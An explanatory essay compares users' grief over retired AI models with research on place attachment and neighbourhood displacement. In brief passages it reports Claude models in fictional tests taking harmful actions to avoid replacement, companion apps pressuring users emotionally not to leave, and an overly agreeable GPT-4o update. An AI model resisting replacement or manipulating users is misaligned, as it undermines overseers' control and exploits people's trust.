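# What Retiring a Familiar AI Model Costs Users: Evidence from Place Attachment Research

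## Why AI models are retired and what disappears with them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a company sets through training. A computer uses these weights to turn a user's text into a reply. Labs, the companies that build and run such models, release new ones every few months and withdraw old ones almost as often. Withdrawing a model from a service is called retirement, and announcing the withdrawal beforehand is called deprecation. Many users treat the change as an ordinary upgrade, but others lose a writing partner, a confidant or a tool whose habits they had spent months learning, and some of them respond with anger or grief. In November 2026, OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, announced that it would retire GPT-5.6, which had been on general release for less than five months. Users called the news painful and the replacement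 inferior, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

### What a user is talking to

ChatGPT is a product with several layers, and the model is only one of them. The app adds text that the user doesn't see to each message, including the system prompt (the lab's standing instructions on tone, tools and conduct), the user's style settings and, if memory is on, notes from earlier conversations. A router, software that assigns messages to models, may then select which model will answer. That model's weights generate the reply, a word or part of a word at a time. Labs train some safety rules into the weights, write others into the system prompt, and enforce others through routing or filters.

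Most of a model's personality, meaning the stable tone, habits and reactions that a user comes to expect, seems to come from its weights. One sign is how much of it is lost when the weights change but the other layers stay the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises users facing a retirement to switch on memory, write custom instructions, and even have Claude draft those instructions from the conversations they most enjoyed. But in *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company concedes that such steps "can only go so far toward preserving or replicating the unique experience". This is Anthropic's judgement, not a measurement, but it is more credible because it runs against the company's interest in smooth transitions.

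A lab can also change a model's manner overnight, without retraining it, by editing its system prompt. OpenAI did this on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Safety rules can also change a model's character for users who valued its closeness. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

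Memory stores details about the user, such as a sister's name or the plot of a half-finished novel, and it can pass intact to the next model. The replacement may then have all the same details and still sound unfamiliar to the user.

### How a familiar model goes missing

Retirement is the most obvious way to lose a model, though the app may hide it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5, according to the change-tracking site Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on 14 October, according to the copy of OpenAI's notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A conversation begun with GPT-5.2 therefore had to change models twice in about four months, while its title and history stayed the same. OpenAI also moves GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build inside ChatGPT, to what it considers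 the closest equivalent model, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

A lab can also update a model and keep its name. Four weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave paying users a revised version of the variant called Sol. In its announcement of 6 August 2026, OpenAI promised more focused answers, less needless formatting, and useful corrections where agreement would not help. The names are easy to confuse. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*, the number in OpenAI's current scheme marks a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna mark lasting tiers of capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol are therefore different models in the same product line.

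Sometimes a model keeps its name but changes for only some users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. According to Releasebot, subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the earlier version as their main model, but would get the changed version if they used up their message allowance.

That last case is a form of rerouting, in which the user's chosen model stays available but another one answers. OpenAI has also rerouted conversations for safety. In October 2025, it was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The policy is clearly meant to protect users, but it could also replace a familiar model when an attached user most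 wanted it.

Removing a feature leaves the model in place but changes what a user can do with it. In May 2026 OpenAI took canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, out of GPT-5.5. Voices are also features, and people grow used to them. In November 2026 someone started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum to ask the company to keep two older speech models because "familiar voices matter".

Finally, a company can close a whole service, as the makers of Soulmate did in 2023. Soulmate was a companion app, a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Closing a service can remove everything at once, including the memory and the record of past conversations, and may leave users with no successor to move to.

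### Leaving the app, leaving the API, deleting the weights

Press reports often fail to distinguish between three events that have very different consequences. A lab can remove a model from the menu in its consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It can remove the model from its API, the paid service that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Or it can delete the weights, after which nobody can run the model again unless another copy exists.

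The first two often happen many months apart, and in either order. OpenAI removed its reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026, with its API shutdown set for December. Developers lost GPT-4.5 in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, but paying ChatGPT users could still select it until 27 June 2026.

One model name in the app can correspond to several entries in the API. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw one GPT-4o entry, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the following February. VentureBeat reported that developers who relied on GPT-4o had about three months to migrate. That was wrong for most developers, because other versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API and two of them will run until 14 January 2027. The report was closer to the truth for people attached to GPT-4o as it behaved in ChatGPT, since the withdrawn entry was the one tuned for chat. Even the same weights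 would feel different through the API, which lacks ChatGPT's system prompt and the user's stored memories.

Cloud companies that resell models set their own retirement dates. In February 2026, Patel, a developer with software running on Microsoft's Azure service, asked on a support forum which GPT-4o date applied, before "my prod goes down". The date was 31 March, more than six weeks after the one reported for ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise warns in *Model deprecations* that Claude models follow separate schedules on Amazon's Bedrock service and the service Google manages.

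Deletion is the rarest of the three. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, found that retirement almost never means erasing the model. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, a decision it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, without specifying what happens to the weights. It also tells developers that some may be able to keep a model running past that date by buying dedicated capacity. In most cases, then, users lose access to a model that the lab could in principle make available again.

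### The labs' reasons

Labs say cost is the main reason they stop running old models, even when they keep the weights. A model can reply only while its weights are in the memory of specialised chips, so every model on offer ties up hardware, whether many people use it or few. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available are roughly proportional to the number it serves. Chips are also scarce, and Anthropic gives making room for new releases as its current reason for retiring old models.

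A large lab can evidently run dozens of old models at once. OpenAI's list of API models awaiting shutdown has 31 entries, with dates between 11 December 2026 and 1 April 2027, and developers can use all of them until those dates. Proportional cost means only that each model adds some expense, which the lab must weigh against other uses for the chips.

Low use is one reason companies retire a model. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI reported a billion weekly users by August 2026, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI has also told developers that a shorter list of models improves reliability and makes it easier to choose the right one.

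Both labs cite safety in their explanations, describing their newer models as safer than the ones they replace. Safety problems can also force a lab to withdraw a model at short notice. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the new version was too agreeable. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content. But safety is also a reason to be cautious about retiring models. In some of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Anthropic lists this among the downsides of retiring models, along with the loss to users who value a particular one.

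### The pace in 2026

The table gives dates for five OpenAI models as of early December 2026. For the first four, the starting date comes from the name of the model's earliest dated API version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is the general release date, which Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| Model | Starting date | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|
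| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (last text versions) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | No date announced |

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 21 months. GPT-5 lasted about six months there and GPT-5.1 about four, and GPT-5.6 Sol will have had five and a half. Developers get much longer, around 16 months for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. So people who talk to a model in the app have the least time with it, though they are the most likely to have formed a bond with it. Business customers fare somewhat better than individuals because administrators of company and university accounts can switch on whatever older models remain during a transition, as described in OpenAI's *Legacy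 Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Anthropic retires models more slowly, though its models also now last less time than they used to. It retired eight Claude models from its API between January and the end of November 2026. Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months and Claude Haiku 3 just over two years, while the newer Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly one year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months. Claude Opus 4.5 will be retired on 22 January 2027, after just under fourteen months. Anthropic tells users to expect retirements, noting that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release.

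### Lost places and unrecognised grief

Place attachment is the emotional bond between a person and a particular place. Psychologists, geographers and planners have studied it for decades, often through people who lost a home to clearance or disaster, or who stayed while their neighbourhood changed. Their findings may help explain the effects of retiring a model because a place, like a model, is shared by many people, has an owner who can close or rebuild it, and supports routines that people seldom notice until they are disrupted. Comparisons with a dead friend or a broken gadget miss much of this, because a friend has no owner and one gadget's failure doesn't affect everyone who has the same gadget. Models still differ from places in that they reply to their users and can be stored and run again after they are retired.

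Ambiguous loss, a term from the study of grief, also fits the ways users lose models. It means a loss without a clear ending, in which what a person lost seems partly still there. The family therapist Pauline Boss developed the idea in the 1970s through work with the families of soldiers missing in action, and later applied it to dementia, where the person is physically present but mentally changed. A model that has been removed from the app but still runs for developers resembles the missing soldier, while one that keeps its name after an update has changed its manner is closer to the person with dementia.

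Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. Kenneth Doka introduced the term in the 1980s for mourners such as a former spouse or a secret partner, who receive no condolences or time off work. Someone who misses a chatbot is in a similar position, made harder because the lab has told everyone else that the change is an improvement.

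## How people become attached to places, and how far a model is like one

Whether a retired model resembles a lost place depends on what ties people to places. Mihaylov and Perkins (2013), in *Community Place Attachment and its Role in Social Capital Development*, quote a 1992 definition of place attachment that draws on several disciplines. The definition describes positive bonds that people develop over time through what they do, feel and think in a place, "sometimes occurring without awareness". Residents may therefore not realize how strong the bond is until something threatens it.

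In 2010 the environmental psychologists Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford sorted definitions of place attachment into a framework of person, place and process. Scannell (2013) explains these terms in *The Bases of Bonding*. "Person" covers who is attached, and whether the place's meaning comes from private experience or from a shared culture or religion. "Place" covers what they are attached to, which may be the people there or the physical setting. "Process" covers the feelings, thoughts and behaviour that make up the bond.

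This account of place attachment applies fairly easily to models. One user may value a model because of a private history of conversations with it, and another because they belong to an online group that prefers it. Users may care about its tone or its skill with contracts, and the bond may consist of affection, memories, or a habit of opening the app before bed.

The psychologist Maria Lewicka reviewed more than 400 articles on place attachment in 2011. *What Have 40 Years of Place Attachment Research Taught Us?*, a summary by the environmental educators' association NAAEE, reports that the strongest predictors of attachment were how long a person had lived in a place and how strong their ties were to the local community. Age, education and mobility were weaker predictors. People rated the physical features of a place at least as highly as its social ones, which mildly supports comparing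 a model to a place, since a model has no neighbours. Lewicka also found that the field had no unifying theory and had paid little attention to how attachment forms.

Length of residence doesn't apply literally to models. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for four months, and few people would call themselves rooted in a town after four months. If users do become attached that fast, frequent contact probably produces the kind of attachment that takes years to form in a neighbourhood. Questionnaire research on places people visit rather than live in gives this idea some support.

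### Measuring the bond

In *The Measurement of Place Attachment*, Williams and Vaske (2003) tested a questionnaire that measures place dependence and place identity separately. Dependence is the practical side of the bond, based on what a place lets someone do better than the alternatives. Williams and Vaske give the example of a kayaker who practises on a modest river because it is close to home, even though there are better rapids elsewhere. Identity is the emotional side, in which the place is part of a person's sense of who they are.

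Respondents rate twelve statements about a named place, six on dependence and six on identity, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "No other place can compare to X" measures dependence, and "I feel X is a part of me" measures identity. Researchers average each set of six to get two scores. One dependence statement is that a similar site would be just as enjoyable. Agreement with it indicates weaker dependence, so researchers reverse its score before averaging. This statement worked badly at three of the four Colorado sites in the study, where answers to it had no significant relation to the dependence factor.

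The Colorado data came from 65 students who had visited all four sites. Williams and Vaske also analysed three earlier samples, the largest of which covered about 2,000 visitors to Shenandoah National Park. In every data set, a statistical model with two kinds of attachment fitted the answers better than a model with one. Four statements for each kind were enough for a reliable score. Researchers still use the scale. *Latent profile characteristics of nature connectedness and place attachment* applies it to older people who practise Tai Chi in city parks.

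Students who had visited Rocky Mountain National Park at least seven times in the past year averaged 4.13 on place identity, compared with 3.02 for those who had visited no more than twice. The most frequent visitors had the highest identity scores at all four sites, but place dependence differed significantly by number of visits at only two. Visiting may create the bond, or people who already feel it may visit more, and a single survey can't separate the two. Someone who talks to a model every night reaches seven conversations in a week, while the park survey counted seven visits over a year.

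Williams and Vaske also split the variation in identity scores by source. Differences between people in how attached they were in general accounted for 12% of it, differences between sites in how much attachment they attracted for 8%, and the particular match of person and site for 47%. If models are similar, a lab can't learn much from a model's popularity about who is attached to it, and would probably find it hard to guess which users will mind its retirement.

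### Whether it is attachment in the psychologist's sense

Psychologists who study infants and couples use "attachment" more narrowly. In John Bowlby's theory, developed from the 1950s onwards, an attached child stays close to a caregiver, runs to them when frightened (a safe haven), explores more boldly when they are near (a secure base), and protests when separated from them. Scannell finds a counterpart to each behaviour in research on places. People return to places they love, children retreat to favourite spots to calm down, travellers like to check in to their hotel before they explore, and people who lose their homes often grieve.

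These parallels could be superficial. Bowlby described a system that evolved to protect infants, in which a threat makes the infant cry or cling and the caregiver's arrival stops this behavior. Nobody has worked out what would trigger a comparable search for a place, and a house can't respond to a person's distress as a caregiver can.

McBain (2010), in *Adult attachment theory and attachment to place*, asked 105 Australian adults to list five important places and rank those that served each attachment function, with questions on comfort, security, expected loss and emotional connection. By McBain's criteria, 78% had an attachment bond with their current home, 54% with a leisure spot and 43% with a previous home. These criteria were lenient, because a place needed only some rank on each function, and the lowest rank meant "not important". The average ratings are more informative. On expected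 loss, the current home scored 3.5 out of 5, a partner 4.2 and a previous home 1.6. The low score for previous homes may mean that attachment to a place fades once people have settled elsewhere, but McBain didn't ask why they had moved, and most may have chosen to.

Scannell tested for the safe-haven response in the laboratory. Students saw strings of letters and decided as fast as they could whether each was a word. Some of the words named places they were attached to. If such places are safe havens, a threat should bring them to mind faster. Scannell had planned to create the threat by flashing a message of failure too briefly to notice, but it had no effect. She then treated the students' own mistakes as the threat. People usually slow down after a mistake, but these students responded faster when the next word named a place they were attached to. That fits the theory, but she chose this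 measure after the planned one had failed, and she says the finding needs replication.

In another of Scannell's experiments, picturing a place they were attached to raised people's self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaning, except among those who tended to keep an emotional distance from places. Scannell had also made some participants feel rejected, and the exercise helped them no more than it helped the others. A safe haven ought to help most when someone is hurt, so this result counts against the idea that places work the way a parent does for an infant. Together, the tests show that many places comfort people who would be sorry to lose them, but not that this comfort comes from the system that binds an infant to a parent.

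The narrow reading is easier to defend for companion apps. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that their users show all four attachment behaviours. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. In experiments, a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned person relieved loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. De Freitas considers the evidence most tentative for users treating the AI as a secure base.

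### Software as a place

Researchers have measured place attachment in software, mostly in software with virtual landscapes. In *Tourism, migration, and the exodus to virtual worlds*, Coulson, Oskis and colleagues (2020) gave 740 players of online games the same attachment questionnaire twice, once about their physical home and once about a place in a virtual world. The physical home scored higher on identity, uniqueness and social bonds, while the virtual place scored higher on feeling. The 55 players (7%) who regarded a virtual place as home rated it equal to a physical home in uniqueness and sense of belonging.

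Later work extends place attachment beyond physical places. *University students' metaverse attachment and its predictors* defines virtual place attachment as a bond with a digital environment that offers comfort, self-expression or belonging, which would cover many chatbots. *Beyond entertainment*, a study of games set in heritage sites, argues that players must find a space credible and meaningful and feel free to act in it, as well as see it convincingly depicted.

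No published study appears to have given chatbot users a place-attachment questionnaire. The closest work is Lai's analysis of 1,482 public posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Loi (2026) reports in *This Is So Claude!* that Lai distinguished instrumental dependence on the model from relational attachment to it. These categories look much like place dependence and place identity, though Lai applied them to what people chose to post rather than to questionnaire answers.

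### Two users, one retirement

An invented example shows what such a questionnaire could add. The questionnaire has eight of Williams and Vaske's statements, four for each kind of attachment, with the place replaced by a model. Dana and Owen subscribe to the same app and have both used the same model for five months. Dana edits technical manuals and has built up a long set of instructions that make the model apply a client's house style and flag inconsistent part names. Owen talks through his day with the model most nights. He thinks other models give better advice but doesn't want to confide in them.

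| Adapted statement | Measures | Dana | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model is the best one for what I do. | Dependence | 5 | 2 |
| I get more satisfaction from this model than any other. | Dependence | 5 | 3 |
| I wouldn't substitute another model for the things I do with it. | Dependence | 5 | 3 |
| No other model can compare to this one. | Dependence | 4 | 2 |
| I feel this model is a part of me. | Identity | 2 | 5 |
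| This model is very special to me. | Identity | 3 | 5 |
| I am very attached to this model. | Identity | 3 | 5 |
| Using this model says a lot about who I am. | Identity | 1 | 3 |

Dana averages 4.75 on dependence and 2.25 on identity, while Owen averages 2.5 and 4.5. Both average 3.5 over all eight statements, so a single attachment score would not show how they differ.

The lab then retires the model and moves both of them to a more capable one, with their saved memories intact. Dana's instructions stop working properly because the new model rewrites sentences that her client wants left alone. She spends three weeks testing new instructions and misses a deadline. Once the new instructions work, her loss is over, and if the new model catches more errors, she ends up better off than before. A refund or help with the changeover would make up for much of her loss.

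Owen still meets his deadlines. The new model has his notes and gives him better advice, but its manner is different, and he no longer looks forward to talking with it. Making the new model more capable or giving him a refund would not help him.

Real users would rarely show only dependence or only identity. Earlier studies with the place questionnaire found that the two were moderately correlated, and many people who confide in a model would also say that no other can compare. Some researchers think that practical use leads to identity over time, in which case Dana could become more like Owen if the model stayed long enough. Anyone adapting the questionnaire would have to check that the statements still fall into two groups when they are about a model.

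### Where a model stops being like a place

In attachment theory, a secure base must be available and responsive, and must encourage exploration without interfering. A home is available and rarely interferes, but it can't respond to people or encourage them. A model can do all of this, at least outwardly, so people may form a stronger bond with a model than research on places would suggest.

A model can also discourage people from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to end a conversation. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. De Freitas attributes this to the urge to look after someone in distress, which normally benefits children and partners. Towns and resorts also market themselves, but they don't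 respond when someone decides to leave. A strong bond with a companion app is therefore weaker evidence that the app was good for the person than a similar bond with a neighbourhood would be for the neighbourhood.

The exact copying of models has no counterpart among places, and its effect on attachment is harder to predict. When Scannell's students listed places that were merely familiar, many named chain outlets that look alike everywhere, but few of the places they were attached to were of that kind. People do become attached to models, however, even though identical copies of a model's weights serve millions of users.

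Loi suggests separating a model's recognisable character from whatever produces it. The same character could appear in a new conversation or even in a different model, and a continuing conversation could lose it. If users are attached to the character, an exact copy keeps what they value, while an old chat that continues under a new model does not. This is a hypothesis that Loi has not tested. In *Deco* (2026), a small study of turning cherished objects into AI companions, however, most participants were attached to one particular object because of its history with them, though they wanted the digital version to be recognisable more than exact. For a user like Owen, then, the old weights might not be enough without the record of past conversations.

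Copying also makes a retirement reversible where the lab has kept the weights, as the demolition of a neighbourhood never is.

Millions of people may share a model, but each usually talks to it alone, so ties to other residents, one of Lewicka's two strongest predictors of attachment, are mostly missing. Retirement is therefore a smaller loss than displacement in one respect, because users don't lose their neighbours or the practical help neighbours give. It can also be a lonelier loss, because nobody else took part in the user's conversations.

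Place researchers have often treated rootedness as healthy and mobility as a threat, an assumption that Di Masso (2020) questions. This bias could carry over to the comparison with models and make every upgrade look like a forced loss. The students in Scannell's study were attached to three places on average, and new bonds seemed to add to the old ones rather than replace them. A user may likewise grow fond of a new model and still miss the last one.

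### A friend, a product or a pet

If losing a retired model were like losing a friend to death, users would feel deep grief that no substitute could ease and, in time, some acceptance that the friend won't come back. Users may feel such grief, but the loss of a model isn't final in the way a death is. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed posts about such endings from five Reddit communities. Users who thought a change was reversible became trapped in repeated attempts to fix their companion, which bereaved people cannot do. The researchers reject the familiar stages of grief because they lead towards a closure that the loss of a chatbot often lacks. They prefer an account in which people alternate between facing the loss and getting on with life.

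If a retired model is more like a discontinued product, users should be disappointed, complain, and recover once they find something as good. De Freitas describes a survey that tested this fairly directly. Replika users rated how much disappointment and mourning they would expect to feel if they lost their AI companion, a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, or a pet. They did not expect noticeably more disappointment over the companion than over the rest, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except the pet. The product comparison therefore fits the disappointment fairly well but not the mourning. However, these were forecasts by people who had chosen a companion app, and the product comparison may describe someone like Dana perfectly well.

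The pet comparison comes closest in strength of feeling, and it also fits how people treat a companion. Eight of the nine participants in *Deco* described the proposed companion in pet-like terms, which made them more forgiving of its mistakes. A pet responds, doesn't judge, and gives its owner someone to care for. But a pet's death usually affects one household and rarely results from a policy. The comparison doesn't cover a company ending a relationship for a million people at once, or customers asking the company to reconsider.

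Research on place attachment covers the loss of something that someone else owns, since a place, like a model, has an owner. It predicts disrupted routines, sorrow, anger at whoever made the decision, and distress when a place changes but keeps its name. It does not clearly predict protest, because Lewicka found little solid support for the idea that people act to defend the places they are attached to. The number of users who campaign for a model may therefore be a poor guide to how many will miss it.

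## What happened to people who were moved from their neighbourhoods

In 1958 Boston began demolishing 48 acres of its West End, a crowded district of cheap flats. Most residents were Italian American, with Polish, Jewish and Irish families among them. The city had classed the area as a slum in 1953, and some 2,700 families had to leave so that developers could build expensive apartments (Ramsden and Smith, *Remembering the West End*, 2017). Researchers call it displacement when people have to leave a place because someone else decided they must. Much of what they know about its emotional effects begins with the West End, where a research team had started work before the families left.

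### Grief in the West End

Erich Lindemann, the hospital's chief of psychiatry, had studied grief in survivors of a 1942 nightclub fire. The clearance let him study which families would suffer and which would benefit when a crisis hit a whole community at once. He founded a research centre in 1956, and the psychologist Marc Fried became its research director. Fried's team interviewed residents before they moved and again about two years later. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them for eight months before they left. According to the West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal*, the team asked displaced residents whether they had felt sad or depressed when they moved, how long the feeling lasted, and how they felt when the buildings came down.

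Fried reported in 1963 that 26% of 250 women said they still felt sad or depressed two years after the move, and another 20% had felt that way for six months to two years. Fried counted both groups, 46% of the women, as having had a fairly severe grief reaction. Of 316 men, 38% had grieved for a long time.

Asking people whether they felt sad invites them to say yes, so these figures may be somewhat high. The differences between residents are harder to dismiss. Women who liked living in the West End were more likely to grieve than women with mixed or negative feelings about it. People who knew more of the district, or whose closest friends lived there, also tended to grieve more. The team recorded these attachments in interviews before the move, so people idealising the West End once it was gone can't explain the pattern.

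The researchers did not set out to discredit the clearance. Gans wanted to circulate his criticisms of the plans among residents and federal officials, but Lindemann insisted that the project stay neutral. From 1959, members of Lindemann's mental health programme even helped the relocation staff deal with residents they considered "uncooperative".

In Fried's account, a severe loss disrupts a person's relationship to the past, the present and the future. It breaks up routines, relationships and expectations, and often changes the person's physical surroundings. West Enders were especially vulnerable to this because their home extended into the street, where much of their social life took place. Someone who moved to a flat in good condition across the city could lose the daily walk, the people they met along it, and the expectation that both would still be there next year. Fried thought this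 reliance on familiar places and predictable people explained much of the grief, though not all of it.

The comparison with AI models works better for routines and expectations than for relationships with neighbours. Owen, the invented user who confided in his model most nights, could keep his routine after the model was retired but could no longer expect the replies he was used to.

### Three stages and a gardener's term

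In 1992 the psychologists Barbara Brown and Douglas Perkins described what happens to place attachment when something disrupts it. Before the disruption, people take the bond for granted because it is part of ordinary life. During the disruption, they lose their usual supports and have to face how much they relied on them, which is stressful. Afterwards, they cope with the loss and form new attachments, sometimes to the same place in its altered state.

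Brown and Perkins drew these stages from published research on burglaries, voluntary moves and disasters. After a dam failed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, in 1972, officials housed survivors in trailer camps with little regard for who had been neighbours. By contrast, after a landslide buried the Peruvian town of Yungay in 1970, survivors resisted plans to resettle them and rebuilt close to the old site. Cases like these can illustrate the three stages but can't test them, and the account doesn't predict how long each stage will last or how many people will reach the third.

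Mihaylov (2020), drawing on Brown and Perkins, notes that a threat to a neighbourhood may prompt residents to defend it while also disrupting the attachments that made them care. This helps explain why attached people don't always organise to save a place. They may have already lost some of their capacity to resist by the time they understand what they stand to lose.

The psychiatrist Mindy Fullilove uses a stronger term, "root shock", for the traumatic stress of losing all or part of what she calls a person's emotional ecosystem. Gardeners use the term for what happens to a plant torn from the ground, a comparison that one of Fried's respondents, Mrs Borowski, had also made when she saw her old home demolished. *Eminent Domain & African Americans* (Fullilove, 2015) applies the idea to the federal urban renewal programme, which displaced a million people between 1949 and 1973, two-thirds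 of them African American.

Her group interviewed displaced residents, planners, politicians and local historians in five cities, visited the sites and searched the archives. Besides housing, the losses they recorded include jazz clubs, businesses that couldn't relocate, political influence and trust in city government. David Jenkins, whose family lost their house in Philadelphia in the 1950s, remembered that owners received $5,000, too little to buy an equivalent home. Almost fifty years later, his grief had eased but not disappeared. Everyone interviewed, including those who thought urban renewal was a good idea overall, agreed that losing a home was painful and stressful.

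Interviews like these are good evidence of what people can lose, but they don't show how often displacement causes lasting trauma. The Institute for Justice, which published Fullilove's paper, is a law group that campaigns against such seizures of property. Much of the harm also came from segregation, which kept Black families out of other areas while the areas open to them shrank. People who lose access to a chatbot face nothing similar, so the term "root shock" fits a model's retirement poorly, even if their grief is real.

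Other studies support Fullilove on how long the feelings can last. According to The Southwester, the researcher Thursz studied 96 families five years after they had to leave the Southwest district of Washington, DC. Seventy percent of those interviewed had gone back to see the redeveloped area, and a significant number described crying or feeling sick when they did. The nearest equivalent for the user of a retired model is probably reopening an old conversation and getting a reply from the model's successor.

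Hawkins (1971), in *Knowledge of the Social and Emotional Implications of Urban Renewal*, interviewed 61 people from 51 Black households that had moved for a highway project in Lansing, Michigan. Most were not poor, yet 89% recalled some grief over the move and 57% still felt grief four years later. These shares are higher than Fried's partly because Hawkins counted any level of grief, including longing and a tendency to idealise the old place. He also asked about past and present feelings in the same interview, and he acknowledged that he believed relocation could be harmful.

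*Complicated grief associated with Hurricane Katrina* (2011) surveyed 3,088 people from areas hit by the hurricane, using a short screening test for intense, disabling grief that persists after any kind of loss, not only a death. About 29% of respondents named a tangible loss, such as housing or possessions, as their worst, while 3.7% named a death. Moderate to severe grief affected 18.5% of those whose worst loss was a death, compared with at most 10.5% for any other type of loss. But because tangible losses were much more common, they accounted for about half of all such cases. If this holds for AI models, retiring one could cause serious distress in only a small share of users and still affect a large number of people.

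### Moves that went better

By the 1990s some American officials had come to see displacement as a benefit. HOPE VI, a federal programme, paid cities to demolish run-down public housing and replace it with mixed-income developments. The residents went to other public housing or received vouchers to help them rent privately.

The HOPE VI panel study followed 887 residents of five such developments, in Atlantic City, Chicago, Durham, Washington and Richmond, California. Researchers surveyed them in 2001, before they moved, and again in 2003 and 2005. At the start, residents at all five sites described mould, inadequate heat, cockroaches and other conditions that Popkin, in testimony on the study, called intolerable. More than three-quarters said drugs and crime were serious problems, and two-thirds reported major problems with shootings and violence. These conditions were worse than those most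 West Enders had left.

In *The Fate of Displaced Persons and Families*, Goetz (2013) reviews this study alongside smaller ones. Residents who received vouchers moved from neighbourhoods with an average poverty rate of 61% to ones averaging 27%. People who relocated typically felt safer, which Goetz considers the most consistent benefit. But three-quarters reported that their health stayed the same or declined over the study, and moving had no demonstrable positive effect on employment or earnings.

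The panel study had no group of similar residents who stayed put. Its researchers compared the residents' health with that of Black women across the United States, because most of the adults in the study were Black women. This comparison shows how ill the residents were, but not how relocation affected their health. For housing, the researchers found a better comparison in a separate experiment, Moving to Opportunity. About 5.1% of the HOPE VI residents had become homeless or moved in with another household, against 4.4% of comparable families in the experiment who had received no help to move. The similar rates suggest that poverty was mainly responsible, and relocation much less so.

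Relocation in Glasgow also turned out better than the early research would suggest. GoWell, a long-running research programme, surveyed residents of the city's poorer areas from 2006, while the main social landlord was demolishing many of its tower blocks. In 2013 Ade Kearns and Phil Mason concluded from these surveys that relocation from such areas was not always unwelcome and disruptive. Many people had wanted to move, and movers generally rated their new home and neighbourhood as better than the old. The study compared movers with residents who remained in the areas being cleared. Life in an emptying tower block is a low standard, so the comparison shows that moving was better than being left behind, but it is weaker evidence on whether the landlord should have repaired the flats.

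The strongest evidence comes from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that assigned families at random. Between 1994 and 1998, 4,604 families in high-poverty public housing in five American cities entered a lottery. Some won a voucher usable only in a low-poverty area, along with help finding a home there. Others won an ordinary rent voucher, and a control group received no new assistance. Just under half of the families with the restricted voucher used it to move.

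When researchers returned 10 to 15 years later, about 16% of the women offered the restricted voucher had blood sugar in the diabetic range, compared with 20% of the control group. Adults offered it also reported greater well-being, but they earned no more than the control group. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who were under 13 when their families moved with the restricted voucher earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group. Older children gained nothing and may have lost slightly, perhaps because the disruption of moving outweighed the benefit of a shorter time in the better area.

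All these families had volunteered, most of them to get away from gangs and drugs, so Moving to Opportunity measured the benefit of helping people leave a place they want to leave. It didn't measure what happens to people whom a city forces out. The results for older children are more relevant to an AI model's retirement, because they suggest that even a move to a better place sets people back and that they need time to recover. Users have little time to recover when a model lasts only five months in an app.

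### Missing people and missing comparisons

Fried interviewed West Enders before and after the move, but he had no comparison group from a similar district that the city had left alone. Some West Enders would have become depressed over two years anyway, through illness, bereavement or job loss. He asked specifically about the move, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers also noted that the city had failed to find families suitable housing, so some of the distress he attributed to losing the West End may have come from where people ended up.

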